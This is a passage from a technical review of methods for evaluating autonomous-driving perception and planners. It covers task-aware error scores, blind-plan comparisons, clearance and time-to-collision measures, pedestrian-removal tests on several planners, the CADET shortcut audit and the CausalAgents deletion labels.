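Li and Yang illustrate the idea with a vehicle 2 m wide on a road 6 m wide. A cone stands between 2 and 3 m left of the road's centre, clear of the vehicle's path, but the detector places it within 1 m of the centre. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the cone is in the path and 0 otherwise, while braking hard always has a utility of −5. Driving on is therefore better than braking by 5 given the true scene and worse by 5 given the detector's output, so TIP is −10. If the detector had placed the cone on the opposite edge of the road, the position error would have been more than twice as large, but TIP would have been zero because both utilities would have been the same as in the true scene.

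TIP can also register an error that barely changes the plan. In one road-test scene, a vehicle was already slowing gently behind traffic when the detector reported a phantom car just ahead. PKL was small because the vehicle would have slowed anyway. But the planner's response to the phantom had a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of −76.4 m/s³, compared with −0.72 m/s³ without it. Li and Yang asked ten drivers to judge 258 pairs of scenarios on which TIP and PKL disagreed, and the drivers agreed with TIP 61% of the time, which is some evidence in its favor.

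The definition does not fully resolve Li and Yang's own objection. Suppose hitting the cone has a utility of −100 instead of −10. If the detector reports a cone in the path when it is at the edge, the preference for driving on changes from +5 to −95, so TIP is −100. If the detector reports a cone at the edge when it is in the path, the preference for braking changes from +95 to −5, so TIP is again −100. The first error leads to needless braking, which lowers utility by 5. The second leads to a collision, which has a utility 95 lower than braking. With only two actions, TIP is always the same for the two errors because it measures how far the preference moved, not what the resulting plan does in the real scene.

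Their score also depends on the planner's utility function. If that function gives little weight to passing close to cyclists, missing a cyclist will have a TIP close to zero. Li and Yang say that the planner needs thorough validation first, and that scores from different planners can't be compared. Their own planner averaged 111 miles between human interventions in city road tests. Many planners trained by imitation have no utility function, so Li and Yang substitute the probability the network gives each trajectory. The score then measures a change in those probabilities, which needn't reflect danger.

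Results from other planners support judging a plan change by whether it makes the plan safer or less safe, as well as by its size. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compares richer perception with perception that uses less compute on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving. Richer perception worsened the safety loss of PDM-Closed, a published planner, in 44% of the states where it changed that loss. For IDM, a simple car-following planner, the safety loss changed in only 5 of 1,440 states. Both findings rest on few events, but they show that better information can lead to a less safe plan and that the same detections can matter much more to one planner than to another.

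Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested how well displacement tracks collisions. They ran 16 detectors with the same planner, PlanT, in the CARLA simulator and measured displacement as the distance between the plans made from true and detected objects. Across the detectors, average displacement had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of collisions, compared with 0.90 for average precision, a detection score that doesn't depend on the planner. The gap is uncertain because the 16 detectors came from eight designs, each at two stages of training.

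### The blind plan

Overlaying the blind plan on the original scene shows the harm of missing an object and doesn't require a utility function. If the blind plan hits the object and the original plan didn't, the planner's response to the object was preventing a collision.

Removing car A from the example scene with all three objects lengthens the plan from 15 m to 21 m. The planner's reliance on A is relevant to safety because A's rear bumper is 20 m ahead, so the blind plan would run into it. If the vehicle brakes evenly, it would still be moving at about 2.2 m/s on impact.

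When the billboard is the only object, the plan covers 46 m and the blind plan covers 50 m. The billboard stands at the roadside, so neither plan hits anything. The 4 m shift is an incidental plan change, although it is within 2 m of the shift for car A when measured by plan displacement alone.

A collision check alone would still miss some losses of safety. If car A stood 22 m ahead, the planner would stop after 17 m, and the blind plan would still cover 21 m. The shift would be 4 m, the same as for the billboard, and neither plan would hit A, but the final gap would shrink from 5 m to 1 m.

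### Clearance, time to collision and required deceleration

Clearance is the gap between the ego vehicle and another road user at each moment of the plan. Researchers usually summarise it by its smallest value or its average. Comparing the clearance of the original and blind plans shows how much room the ego vehicle gains by responding to an object.

Time to collision and required deceleration measure how urgent the situation is before the planner responds. Let $R$ be the distance to an object ahead, $\Delta v$ the speed at which the ego vehicle is closing on it, and $t_r$ the reaction time. If the object keeps its speed,

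$$\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{R}{\Delta v} \qquad\qquad a_{\mathrm{req}} = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t_r)}$$

Time to collision (TTC) is how long the vehicle has before impact if nothing changes, and required deceleration is the constant braking that would just avoid the impact. Car A is 20 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, so the TTC is 2 seconds. The required deceleration is 2.5 m/s² if braking starts immediately and 2.9 m/s² if it starts after a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

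The two measures can rank hazards differently. If braking starts instantly, required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC. A vehicle closing at 30 m/s on a stopped car 60 m ahead also has a TTC of 2 seconds, but must brake at 7.5 m/s². *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) sets its most severe category at above 6 m/s² for braking and below 1 second for TTC. The 30 m/s case therefore falls in that category by required deceleration but not by TTC.

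Kaul and colleagues score phantoms and misses separately. For a miss, they take the highest deceleration required at any moment, because a single instant can make a miss dangerous. For a phantom, they multiply the average needless braking by its duration, which gives the speed lost. One phantom about 20 m ahead lasted 19 seconds and never required more than 1.6 m/s² of braking, but the speed lost added up to 7.2 m/s. The same distinction applies to scene interventions. Removing an object tests whether the planner would hit something, and inserting one can also reveal needless caution.

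Required deceleration can be misleading when the object isn't in the vehicle's way. Kaul and colleagues score an object if it could reach the ego vehicle under broad assumptions about how both might move, and they use no lane information. Among the missed cars in nuScenes that required braking above 4 m/s², about 90% were outside the ego vehicle's path, and their median sideways distance was more than 20 m. They recommend using the scores to find candidate cases, which then need further checks. Laying a blind plan over the scene avoids much of this problem because it uses the path the planner chose.

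### Large shifts without enough room

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExceptionDrive*, measured shift and clearance on the same plans. They used an image editor to insert hazards such as blocked lanes and damaged road surfaces into nuScenes images, and marked the area the vehicle must avoid. The benchmark has 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. They scored seven planners by the average shift between the plans for the original and edited scenes, the share of edited scenes in which the vehicle entered the hazard area, and a clearance score. The clearance score for a scene is 0 if the vehicle enters the area. Otherwise, it is the vehicle's smallest distance from the area divided by the required distance, capped at 1.

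| Planner | Average shift (m) | Entered hazard area | Clearance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impromptu VLA | 2.20 | 78.9% | 19.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.97 | 81.9% | 10.4% |
| LightEMMA | 1.68 | 79.5% | 18.7% |
| VAD | 1.68 | 80.3% | 13.9% |
| ST-P3 | 1.57 | 78.1% | 21.0% |
| OmniDrive | 1.40 | 83.4% | 9.5% |
| DrivoR | 1.25 | 92.1% | 4.9% |

Luo and colleagues emphasise that Impromptu VLA had the largest shift but was not the safest. It still had the second-best clearance score, though, so AutoVLA is a better example of how a larger shift doesn't imply greater safety. AutoVLA moved 0.4 m further than ST-P3 on average but had half its clearance score. Shift was still somewhat related to safety here, since the two planners that moved least also had the two lowest clearance scores.

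The table doesn't show how much of each planner's clearance came from responding to the hazard. The plan for the original scene is a blind plan, made before the hazard existed, but Luo and colleagues use it only to calculate the shift and don't score it against the hazard area. ST-P3 might have the best clearance because it responds well, or because it plans shorter trajectories that never reach the hazard.

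### A check-up for six planners

Yang and colleagues designed their study to separate these two explanations. They tested three planners trained on nuPlan data (LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2), one trained in CARLA (SimLingo), and two vision-language-action models, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5. Each planner received the original frame, the frame with one pedestrian removed, and the frame with a night-style darkening. Call the three plans $X^O$, $X^R$ and $X^N$. The study uses two displacements, each averaged over the 2.5-second horizon:

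$$F = \mathrm{ADE}(X^O, X^R) \qquad\qquad I = \mathrm{ADE}(X^O, X^N)$$

$F$ is the change in the plan caused by removing the pedestrian. $I$, called interference, is the change caused by the darkening. The lighting ratio is the average $F$ divided by the average $I$. It should be far above 1 for a planner that responds to the pedestrian and ignores the lighting.

They checked the edits with a separate detection program, which found the pedestrian in every original image, 8.5% of the images after removal and 89.9% of the darkened images. They also repainted patches of empty road, a control that Panda and colleagues lacked. The effect of repainting was 5–17% of the effect of removing the pedestrian, so most of $F$ comes from the pedestrian.

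The lighting ratio ranged from 0.23 to 0.47 across the six planners, so darkening the image moved every planner's plan at least twice as far as removing the pedestrian. Correctly continuing past a harmless pedestrian also lowers the ratio, so these values don't prove that the planners ignored pedestrians they should have responded to. The large response to lighting is more informative. A careful driver might slow down in the dark, but planned speed rose by 37% for DiffusionDrive, 16% for SimLingo and 12% for LTF, and their plans passed 0.24–0.47 m closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2, the only planner that also uses laser scans, slowed by 8%.

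#### Counting avoidance

To tell whether a plan moved away from the pedestrian, Yang and colleagues calculate the clearance at each moment from the pedestrian's recorded future position $P_t$:

$$c_t(X) = \lVert X_t - P_t \rVert - 1.0\ \text{m} - 0.4\ \text{m}$$

The subtracted lengths are half the ego vehicle's width and the radius of a standing adult. Let $S$ be the average clearance over the horizon, with values capped at 10 m, and let $\Delta S$ be $S$ for the original plan minus $S$ for the blind plan. A response counts as genuine avoidance if $F$ and $\Delta S$ are both at least 0.5 m and, where a darkened version exists, $F$ is larger than $I$.

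They applied this test to 246 Singapore scenes from NAVSIM, a planning benchmark based on nuPlan recordings. At the recorded speeds, 35 of the 1,476 planner-scene combinations met all the conditions. They then added the runs at imposed speeds of 4 and 8 m/s and kept only the cases in which the blind plan came within 1 m of the pedestrian and so required a response. Of these 787 cases, 15 (1.9%) showed genuine avoidance. The median change in clearance was between 0.00 and 0.03 m for every planner.

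Most of the 35 responses at the recorded speeds came when the blind plan would have kept at least 1 m from the pedestrian anyway. Only 53 cases at those speeds needed a response, and the planner genuinely avoided the pedestrian in one of them. Judged by plan displacement alone, the other responses would have looked like evidence that the planner protects pedestrians.

Among 121 cases in which the plan moved, the clearance increased in 43 and decreased in 42, but the planners differed a great deal. SimLingo's plan moved toward the pedestrian in 32 scenes and away in 13. If the two sets of counts cover the same cases, the other five planners together moved away 30 times and toward the pedestrian 10 times. DiffusionDrive reacted in few scenes, but its median gain in clearance when it did react was 2.16 m. The even split describes the planners as a group and doesn't show that each one moves at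 random.

#### Four more readings

On the nuScenes frames, Yang and colleagues measured how far each planner plans to drive and how its response relates to the danger. Exposure is the median ratio of the planned distance to the distance the human driver covered. A value of 0.5 means the planner typically plans to drive half as far as the human did.

Hazard sensitivity measures how much safer the plan is with the pedestrian visible, in cases where the blind plan comes within 1 m. It averages four differences between the original and blind plans:

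$$\mathrm{HS} = \tfrac14\Big[\Delta_{\text{contact}} + \Delta_{\text{gap}} + \Delta_{\text{time}} + \tanh\!\big(\Delta S / 1\ \text{m}\big)\Big]$$

The contact term uses 1 for a plan that never touches the pedestrian and 0 for one that does. The gap term uses the smallest clearance in metres, limited to between 0 and 1. The time term uses the share of the horizon that passes before the clearance falls below 1 m. The tanh keeps the last term between −1 and 1, so the score lies in that range.

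In the example scene, the plan responds strongly to car A. The calculation measures clearance between the bumpers over the example's 5-second horizon and assumes even braking. The original plan never comes within 1 m of A, while the blind plan does after about 2.9 seconds and then hits it. The contact and gap differences are both 1, the time difference is 0.42, and the average clearance differs by about 3 m, so the last term is almost 1. These give a hazard sensitivity of about 0.85.

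Scaling is the rank correlation between hazard sensitivity and required deceleration, which Yang and colleagues calculate for a vehicle that must stop 2 m short of the pedestrian. It is positive if the planner's response protects the pedestrian more when the danger is greater. Specificity covers the remaining cases, where the blind plan stays at least 1 m away:

$$\mathrm{SP} = \exp\!\left(-F / 0.5\ \text{m}\right)$$

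A plan that doesn't move when the pedestrian disappears has a specificity of 1, and one that moves 0.5 m has a specificity of 0.37. A planner that never responds to pedestrians would also score 1, so specificity is meaningful only alongside hazard sensitivity.

| Planner | Exposure | Hazard sensitivity | Scaling | Specificity | Lighting ratio | Collisions at 8 m/s (original / blind plan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
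| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.28 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 7.6% / 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 9.9% / 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 3.1% / 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 40.5% / 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 32.1% / 29.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 11.2% / 11.2% |
| Recorded human | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.13 | – | – | – |

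The planners' hazard sensitivity ranges from 0.00 to 0.10, compared with 0.57 for the recorded human. Yang and colleagues calculate the human figure by comparing the human's trajectory, instead of the original plan, with each planner's blind plan. They describe it as a reference because the two trajectories differ for reasons other than the pedestrian. If the figure includes frames with an imposed speed, one such reason is that the blind plan starts at up to 8 m/s when the human may have been standing still. This problem doesn't affect the planners' scores because both plans start at the same speed.

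The scaling results are weaker evidence. Only DiffusionDrive and SimLingo have confidence intervals that exclude zero, and the human's correlation is just 0.13. When hazard sensitivity is close to zero everywhere, its correlation with danger mostly reflects small fluctuations.

Collisions with the pedestrian's recorded path depended more on the planned distance than on whether the pedestrian was visible. Removing the pedestrian changed the collision rate at 8 m/s by at most 3.9 percentage points, while the rates of the six planners ranged from 3.1% to 40.5%. SimLingo planned the longest trajectories and collided most. DiffusionDrive's trajectories were so short that they seldom reached the pedestrian. Planned distance doesn't fully explain the collision rates, since AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 planned similar distances but AutoVLA collided almost three times as often. DiffusionDriveV2 collided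 half as often when the pedestrian was visible as when the pedestrian was removed, which is the clearest sign in the table of a useful response to the pedestrian. But the numbers are small, and for every planner a visible pedestrian turned safe plans into collisions about as often as it turned collisions into safe plans.

The nuScenes error against the human's path reflects none of this. The removals changed it by at most 0.07 m, and it even fell slightly for DiffusionDriveV2, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5.

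### How much the check-up can establish

Yang and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves, including the 0.5 m needed for avoidance and the 1 m that defines when a response is needed. The 0.5 m threshold is lenient. If a pedestrian stands straight ahead, braking at only 0.5 m/s² throughout the 2.5 seconds shortens the plan by about 0.5 m on average, and Kaul and colleagues class braking up to 2 m/s² as comfortable. The median clearance change of at most 0.03 m doesn't depend on the avoidance threshold, so lowering the threshold would not make the typical plan count as a response.

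The 1 m threshold has more influence because it decides which cases count. A driver may reasonably slow for a child on the kerb even if the car's path would pass 1.5 m away. Yang and colleagues count any plan change in such a case as a fault, which lowers specificity. Their reference value of 0.8 corresponds to a shift of only 11 cm. A planner that is cautious around pedestrians can therefore have the same specificity as one that is unsteady, and telling them apart requires the direction of the shift.

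The pedestrians' movements come from recordings, so they don't react to the plan. PKL makes the same assumption, but it has a larger effect here because the clearance calculation uses the pedestrian's exact path. Many of these pedestrians were near a stationary vehicle. Some may have walked in front of it because it had stopped, and would have waited if it had approached at 8 m/s. The share of cases that needed a response is therefore probably higher than it would be in real traffic. This does less to excuse the planners' lack of response, because a planner can't be sure that a pedestrian near its path will wait.

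The imposed speeds account for 734 of the 787 cases that needed a response. They also make the inputs inconsistent, because the camera images come from a vehicle at rest while the speed input is that of a moving one, and AutoVLA receives four successive frames from each camera. At 8 m/s with a pedestrian 6 m ahead, Yang and colleagues' formula gives a required deceleration of 8 m/s², which is close to the limit of emergency braking. The avoidance rate was the same at the recorded speeds, but that is based on one response in 53 cases, so the true rate there could be as high as about 10%.

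SimLingo learned to drive in a simulator, but Yang and colleagues ran it on real images, so its large shifts toward pedestrians may reflect unfamiliar images more than a general fault. LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 were also outside their training data on the nuScenes frames, which Yang and colleagues cropped to imitate the wider view these planners expect. On the NAVSIM scenes, which supplied the 1.9% figure, only SimLingo was outside its training data. The weak response to pedestrians appears on both sets of recordings, so unfamiliar images are unlikely to explain it fully.

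The differences between planners are less certain than the overall finding. Yang and colleagues estimate that measuring hazard sensitivity takes hundreds of frames in which a response is needed, so the gap between 0.02 and 0.06 is too uncertain to guide the choice of a planner. The planners ranked in the same order by exposure and specificity on Singapore frames as on Boston frames, but the researchers' prediction that hazard sensitivity would stay below 0.15 was not confidently confirmed. A larger sample would make these estimates more precise, but it wouldn't settle whether a planner should have yielded in a given frame.

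## Tests in which the right answer is known

Recordings alone can't show whether a planner should have yielded in a given frame, because each one captures only a single drive through a scene. If the driver slowed beside a mailbox, the recording doesn't show how the same driver would have passed that spot without the mailbox, so the data can't establish whether a planner responded to it correctly.

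More data doesn't always help. Guo and colleagues consider a coincidence that holds in every environment the training data covers. If the recorded drivers always slowed near mailboxes, a mailbox would predict braking as reliably as a pedestrian does. A planner trained on those drives may respond strongly to both, and equally in sun, rain and darkness. Neither the size nor the consistency of the plan change would distinguish the mailbox from the pedestrian. The labels that mark which dependencies are wrong have to come from outside the recordings.

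### Plan change weighted by geometry

Guo and colleagues take that label from the geometry of the scene. Their method, CADET, starts from the planner's reliance on each object $i$, which they measure by neutralising the object's internal vector:

$$r_i = \lVert f(Q, e) - f_{\setminus i}(Q, e) \rVert$$

Here $f$ is the planner, $Q$ the set of object vectors, $e$ the ego vehicle's state, and $f_{\setminus i}$ the planner with object $i$ neutralised. Dividing $r_i$ by the largest value in the frame gives an influence $\tilde I_i$ between 0 and 1.

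They then estimate, without consulting the plan, whether the object could physically affect the ego vehicle:

$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \cdot \omega_i$$

The detector's confidence in the object is $c_i$. The path term $\pi_i$ is the overlap between the object, including its predicted short-term movement, and the corridor the ego vehicle can drive through. The urgency $\tau_i$ rises from 0 towards 1 as the time to collision falls, and it is 0 for objects that are static, off the path or moving away. The weight $\omega_i$ depends on the object's class and is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. Guo and colleagues call $\rho_i$ a physics prior. The combined score is

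$$\mathrm{PCR}_i = \tilde I_i \,(1 - \rho_i)\,(1 + \lambda \sigma_i)$$

where $\sigma_i$ measures how much the object's influence varies between environments and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that variation. The score is high when the planner relies on an object that could hardly affect it. Guo and colleagues flag objects that score above 0.5, and they set the score to zero whenever $\rho_i$ is at least 0.6.

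In the example scene with all three objects present, car A is the only one whose removal changes the plan, so its influence is 1. Its prior is 0.9 because it is in the corridor and has a detector confidence of 0.9 and a class weight of 1. Its score before the cut-off is 0.1, and the method doesn't flag it. When the billboard is alone on the road, its influence is 1 and its prior is 0, so it scores 1 and the method flags it. With the cars present, the method misses the billboard, as the simple removal test did.

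The cut-off at 0.6, which Guo and colleagues present as a guarantee that the method never flags a plausible hazard, has no effect at their settings unless the $\sigma$ term contributes. Without that term, an object with a prior of 0.6 can't score above 0.4 anyway. The $\sigma$ term needs repeated estimates of the same object in different environments, which an audit of single frames doesn't provide. This probably explains why moving the cut-off between 0.4 and 0.8 barely changed their results.

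Scaling by the largest value in the frame has a larger effect. Some object in every frame has an influence of 1, even if removing it moves the plan by only a centimetre, so a frame without real hazards can produce a flag from a shift too small to distinguish from noise. A strong hazard can also keep other large shifts from being flagged. If removing a braking car moves the plan 10 m and removing a mailbox moves it 4 m, the mailbox has an influence of 0.4, which is below the threshold.

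### Two planted shortcuts

Guo and colleagues wrote both the scenes and the planner so that they could test the method against known answers. Their benchmark, SpurGen, has 400 simple synthetic scenes set in sun, rain or darkness. In each, the ego vehicle is closing on a vehicle ahead, another vehicle is cutting in from the side, and one to five trees stand beside the road. Some scenes also contain a billboard or a mailbox.

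The planner is a set of rules that brake for the real hazards, with extra caution for pedestrians at night and for vehicles cutting in during rain. Guo and colleagues added two faults, so the planner also brakes for mailboxes in every environment and for billboards only in sunshine. They therefore know which of the roughly 1,790 objects the planner wrongly relies on (about 265).

They compared four ways of finding those objects. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are shortcuts, recall is the share of shortcuts that the method flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

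| Rule for flagging an object | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with heavy perception noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large plan change | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Low physics prior | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Influence varies with environment | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Combined score | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Ranking by plan change finds nearly all the shortcuts, but it also flags the vehicles and pedestrians that the planner rightly brakes for. Its precision and recall imply roughly 470 false alarms, compared with about 12 for the combined score. The physics prior alone flags every tree, although the planner ignores trees. The test for variation between environments catches the billboards but misses the mailboxes, because their effect is the same in every environment. It also flags pedestrians, because the planner is more cautious around them at night, which looks like an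 unstable dependency.

The precision of 0.34 depends heavily on the mix of objects. The version of the benchmark that Guo and colleagues describe in detail has 555 real hazards and 255 cases of wrong reliance. A method that flagged all of these and nothing else would have a precision of 0.31. With twice as many mailboxes, the same method would have a much higher precision. The false alarms occur because plan change by itself can't separate a justified response from an unjustified one, and this finding carries over to other planners.

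The combined score's accuracy also depends on the planner. Guo and colleagues repeated the test with three other versions of their rules, and F1 ranged from 0.61 for the version that relied least on the shortcuts to 0.96 for the one that relied most. A well-trained planner probably relies only weakly on shortcuts, so the lower figure may better indicate how the method would perform on one.

### A stability score of exactly 1.00

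Guo and colleagues also tested whether removing the flagged objects repairs the planner. They neutralised those objects, ran the planner again and used the new plan. A repaired planner's plan shouldn't change when someone deletes or adds an irrelevant object.

Guo and colleagues show that the obvious measure of stability, one minus the average plan change after deleting every object with a low physics prior, is circular if the repair has already deleted those objects. The test then has nothing left to delete, so the plan can't change and the score is exactly 1.00. All four versions of their planner scored 1.00, and would have even if the prior had been wrong about every object.

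They replaced the measure with two others. One deletes objects that are static and well clear of the corridor, according to the settings that generated the scene, and leaves borderline objects in place. The other adds an irrelevant object beside the road, runs the whole procedure, including flagging and repair, with and without it, and compares the two plans. The object wasn't there during the original audit, so no earlier choice of flags can have accounted for it.

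| Repair | Circular stability | Deleting known irrelevant objects | Inserting an irrelevant object | Share of objects deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.822 | – |
| Delete all with a low prior | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 67% |
| Delete those the combined score flags | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.969 | 13% |

The new measures remove the guaranteed 1.00 but not all of the overlap with the prior. Guo and colleagues argue that the selection of known irrelevant objects shares no factor with the prior, because it ignores time to collision, class and detector confidence. But the selection does use distance from the corridor, which is nearly what the path term in the prior measures. A repair that deletes everything outside the corridor will therefore do well when all the test objects are outside it.

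Judging by stability alone would favor the cruder repair, which deletes two thirds of the scene. The planner never relied on 72% of the deleted objects. Deleting everything would make the planner perfectly stable, but it would then ignore all traffic. Guo and colleagues therefore also change a real hazard, for instance by making the car ahead brake, and record how often the plan changes in the right direction. The unrepaired planner's plan did so in 69% of cases. Deleting every object with a large influence reduced this to 17%, even though it gave the same stability on the insertion test as the combined score, 0.97.

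The other two repairs both keep the rate at 69%, so this check doesn't distinguish between them. On SpurGen, deleting everything with a low prior is more stable than the selective repair and equally responsive. But deleting by prior gives the same list for every planner, so as an audit it can't show which objects a particular planner depends on. It may also be riskier on a trained network, since Roelofs and colleagues found that forecasting models change their output more when more road users are deleted.

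### The audit of SparseDrive

SparseDrive is a published planner that detects objects in six camera images and plans from its 50 most confident detections. Guo and colleagues ran it on 81 nuScenes frames. For each of 4,016 detected objects, they set the object's vector to zero and reran only the planning stage. They also cleared the planner's memory of earlier frames, so each frame was processed independently.

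The average relative change in the plan was 0.046 for objects with a prior of at least 0.6, about 9.5 times the 0.005 for objects with a prior below 0.2. This suggests that SparseDrive mostly responds to objects that could matter. The pattern can fail in single frames, however, since the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as a typical relevant one.

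That comparison is between a maximum and a mean. Each frame had about 40 irrelevant objects and, on average, fewer than one relevant object, so the largest effect among the 40 would stand out even if none of them were especially important. SparseDrive also selects one trajectory as its output, so a small disturbance could change the selection and shift the output by a large amount. It would be fairer to compare the most influential irrelevant object with the most influential object in an equally large sample of relevant ones.

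Deleting the flagged objects, 1.63 per frame on average, raised the average error against the human path (the L2 error) from 0.89 m to 0.96 m and planned collisions from 0.00% to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the error doesn't reflect a change in what the planner relies on. They did remove the objects, so the planner's failure to respond can't be the explanation. But they also report that the new plans stayed close to the original ones, which means any measure of the plan would have changed little. The audit would be stronger evidence if the deletions had moved the plan by metres while the error stayed the same.

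The repair also left most of the sensitivity in place. Even on the circular measure, which favors the repair, deleting all the low-prior objects together changed SparseDrive's plan by 0.113 before the repair and 0.104 after it. The flagged objects therefore account for less than a tenth of the effect. The rest may come from many objects that each have a small influence, a kind of dependency that Guo and colleagues say their object-by-object score can't detect.

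### What a geometric label misses

The same team made the benchmark and the physics prior, and both rest on the same idea of what is irrelevant. The two planted shortcuts, mailboxes and billboards, are usually beside the road, where the prior is close to zero. The prior averages 0.06 for mailboxes and 0.00 for billboards, compared with 0.78 for vehicles and 0.82 for pedestrians. The method held up when Guo and colleagues added noise to positions, speeds and detector confidence. This shows that the method is robust to measurement errors, but not whether distance from the corridor is the right criterion for relevance.

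The method would miss a shortcut that involves an object inside the corridor. Suppose a planner brakes unusually hard behind white vans because the vans in its training data often stopped to make deliveries. A white van ahead overlaps the path, so its prior is high and the method protects the planner's response to it, no matter how exaggerated it is.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Guo and colleagues use a corridor with a 2 m half-width, so a pedestrian standing at the kerb 3 m to the side of the path is outside it. She isn't moving, so her predicted position is outside it too, and the urgency term is zero. The extra weight for pedestrians multiplies that zero, so it has no effect. If the planner slows for her more than for anything else in the frame, she scores 1, and the repair deletes her from the planner's input.

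A careful driver would slow for her in case she steps out. The specificity measure in the check-up of six planners has the same weakness. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method occasionally flags a slow, distant vehicle that is about to cut in. SpurGen can't measure how often this would happen on real roads, because nearly all its hazards are already in the corridor or moving into it.

### Labels from annotators

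People judging a traffic scene can take account of a pedestrian's posture or a driver's likely intentions. Roelofs and colleagues built CausalAgents on such judgements four years before the SparseDrive audit. Their annotators watched 20-second segments of the Waymo recordings, with camera images and a three-dimensional view.

The annotators were told to mark a road user as causal if they were unsure. About 24% of the causal road users were marked by only one of the five annotators. This approach leans towards labeling too many road users as causal, which makes the non-causal label more trustworthy. Deleting non-causal road users shouldn't change the vehicle's path, so a good forecast shouldn't change either.

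Roelofs and colleagues tested this on three kinds of forecasting model, some trained to predict only the recorded vehicle and others to predict all road users. The error is the distance between the recorded path and the closest of six predicted ones, averaged over horizons of 3, 5 and 8 seconds. The table shows the effect of deleting all the non-causal road users.

| Model | Original error | Error after deletion | Average absolute change | Change as share of original |
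|---|---|---|---|---|
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m | 37.5% |
| MultiPath++, trained on all road users | 0.900 m | 0.945 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% |

Across all the versions tested, the average absolute change was 25–38% of the original error. Which model counts as most robust depends on whether the change is measured in metres or as a percentage of the original error (the last two columns). MultiPath++ trained on all road users had the largest change in metres but the smallest as a percentage, because its original error was so large. The change was 0.1 m or less in most scenes, but more than a metre in a few, and as much as 8 m in some.

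One explanation Roelofs and colleagues offer is that the models infer the shape of the road from the vehicles on it. After the deletions, some predictions broke the rules of the map, although the models still had the map as input. Parked cars may therefore be useful evidence of where the road goes, even when no driver would respond to any one of them. Roelofs and colleagues also found that models trained for too long were more sensitive to the deletions. Randomly dropping stationary road users during training reduced the average absolute change for MultiPath++ trained on all road users from 0.226 m to 0.183 m.

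Researchers still use the labels. *ControlledShifts* (2026) describes a benchmark that trains forecasters on ordinary scenes and tests them on the 15% with the most non-causal road users, after deleting those road users. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) notes that two later forecasting methods, CRiTIC and CaDeT, learn to suppress non-causal information and report gains in robustness. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) applies the same deletion test and expresses robustness as

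$$\left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{\text{original error}}\right) \times 100$$

where $\Delta$ is the average absolute change. MultiPath++ would score 62.5 on this scale. Like specificity, the scale gives a perfect score to a model that ignores all other road users.

### Effects computed in a simulator

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, found two problems with the CausalAgents test. First, Roelofs and colleagues told annotators not to trace chains of influence, so in a queue of five cars only the one directly ahead counts as causal, even though the whole queue slows if the front car brakes. Second, each label applies to a single road user, but the main test deletes all the non-causal ones together. A group can matter even if no single member does, as with the two cars at the T-junction, so the recorded path may no longer be the right answer after the deletion.

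To get true effects, Rahimi and colleagues used ORCA, a program that simulates people walking and avoiding each other. They ran each scene with 8 to 18 people, then ran it again without one of them. The removed person's true effect $\mathcal{E}_i$ is the average distance between the paths that one chosen walker, the ego agent, took in the two runs. The ego agent often changed its path when more than two non-causal people were removed, which confirms the problem with deleting groups.

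They trained six forecasting models on the simulated scenes and compared the size of each model's response with the true effect:

$$\mathrm{ACE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big|\, \lVert \hat y_{\varnothing} - \hat y_i \rVert - \mathcal{E}_i \,\Big|$$

Here $K$ is the number of other people in the scene, $\hat y_{\varnothing}$ is the forecast for the full scene and $\hat y_i$ is the forecast without person $i$. The average error was between 0.024 and 0.049 for non-causal people, between 0.330 and 0.723 for people who directly influenced the ego agent, and between 0.354 and 0.724 for people who influenced it only through others. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the models are already fairly robust to irrelevant people, and that their main weakness is underestimating real influences, especially indirect ones.

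Part of the gap comes from how error is measured. A model that never responded to anyone would have almost no error on non-causal people, because their true effect is close to zero, but its error on causal people would equal their full effect. The measure also compares only distances, so a forecast that moves the right distance in the wrong direction has no error. There is better evidence for the underestimation, because in a separate comparison for one model, AutoBots, most estimates were below the true effects. The model with the lowest ordinary forecast error (0.237) also had the highest error on direct influences (0.723), so forecasting a path accurately didn't imply estimating its causes accurately.

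The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Rahimi and colleagues deleted only one person at a time when testing the models. In the matched comparison by Roelofs and colleagues, non-causal road users also had much less effect than causal ones. But the simulated walkers follow simple rules in an open area, so the size of the indirect effects may differ in road traffic.

### Objects that could become relevant

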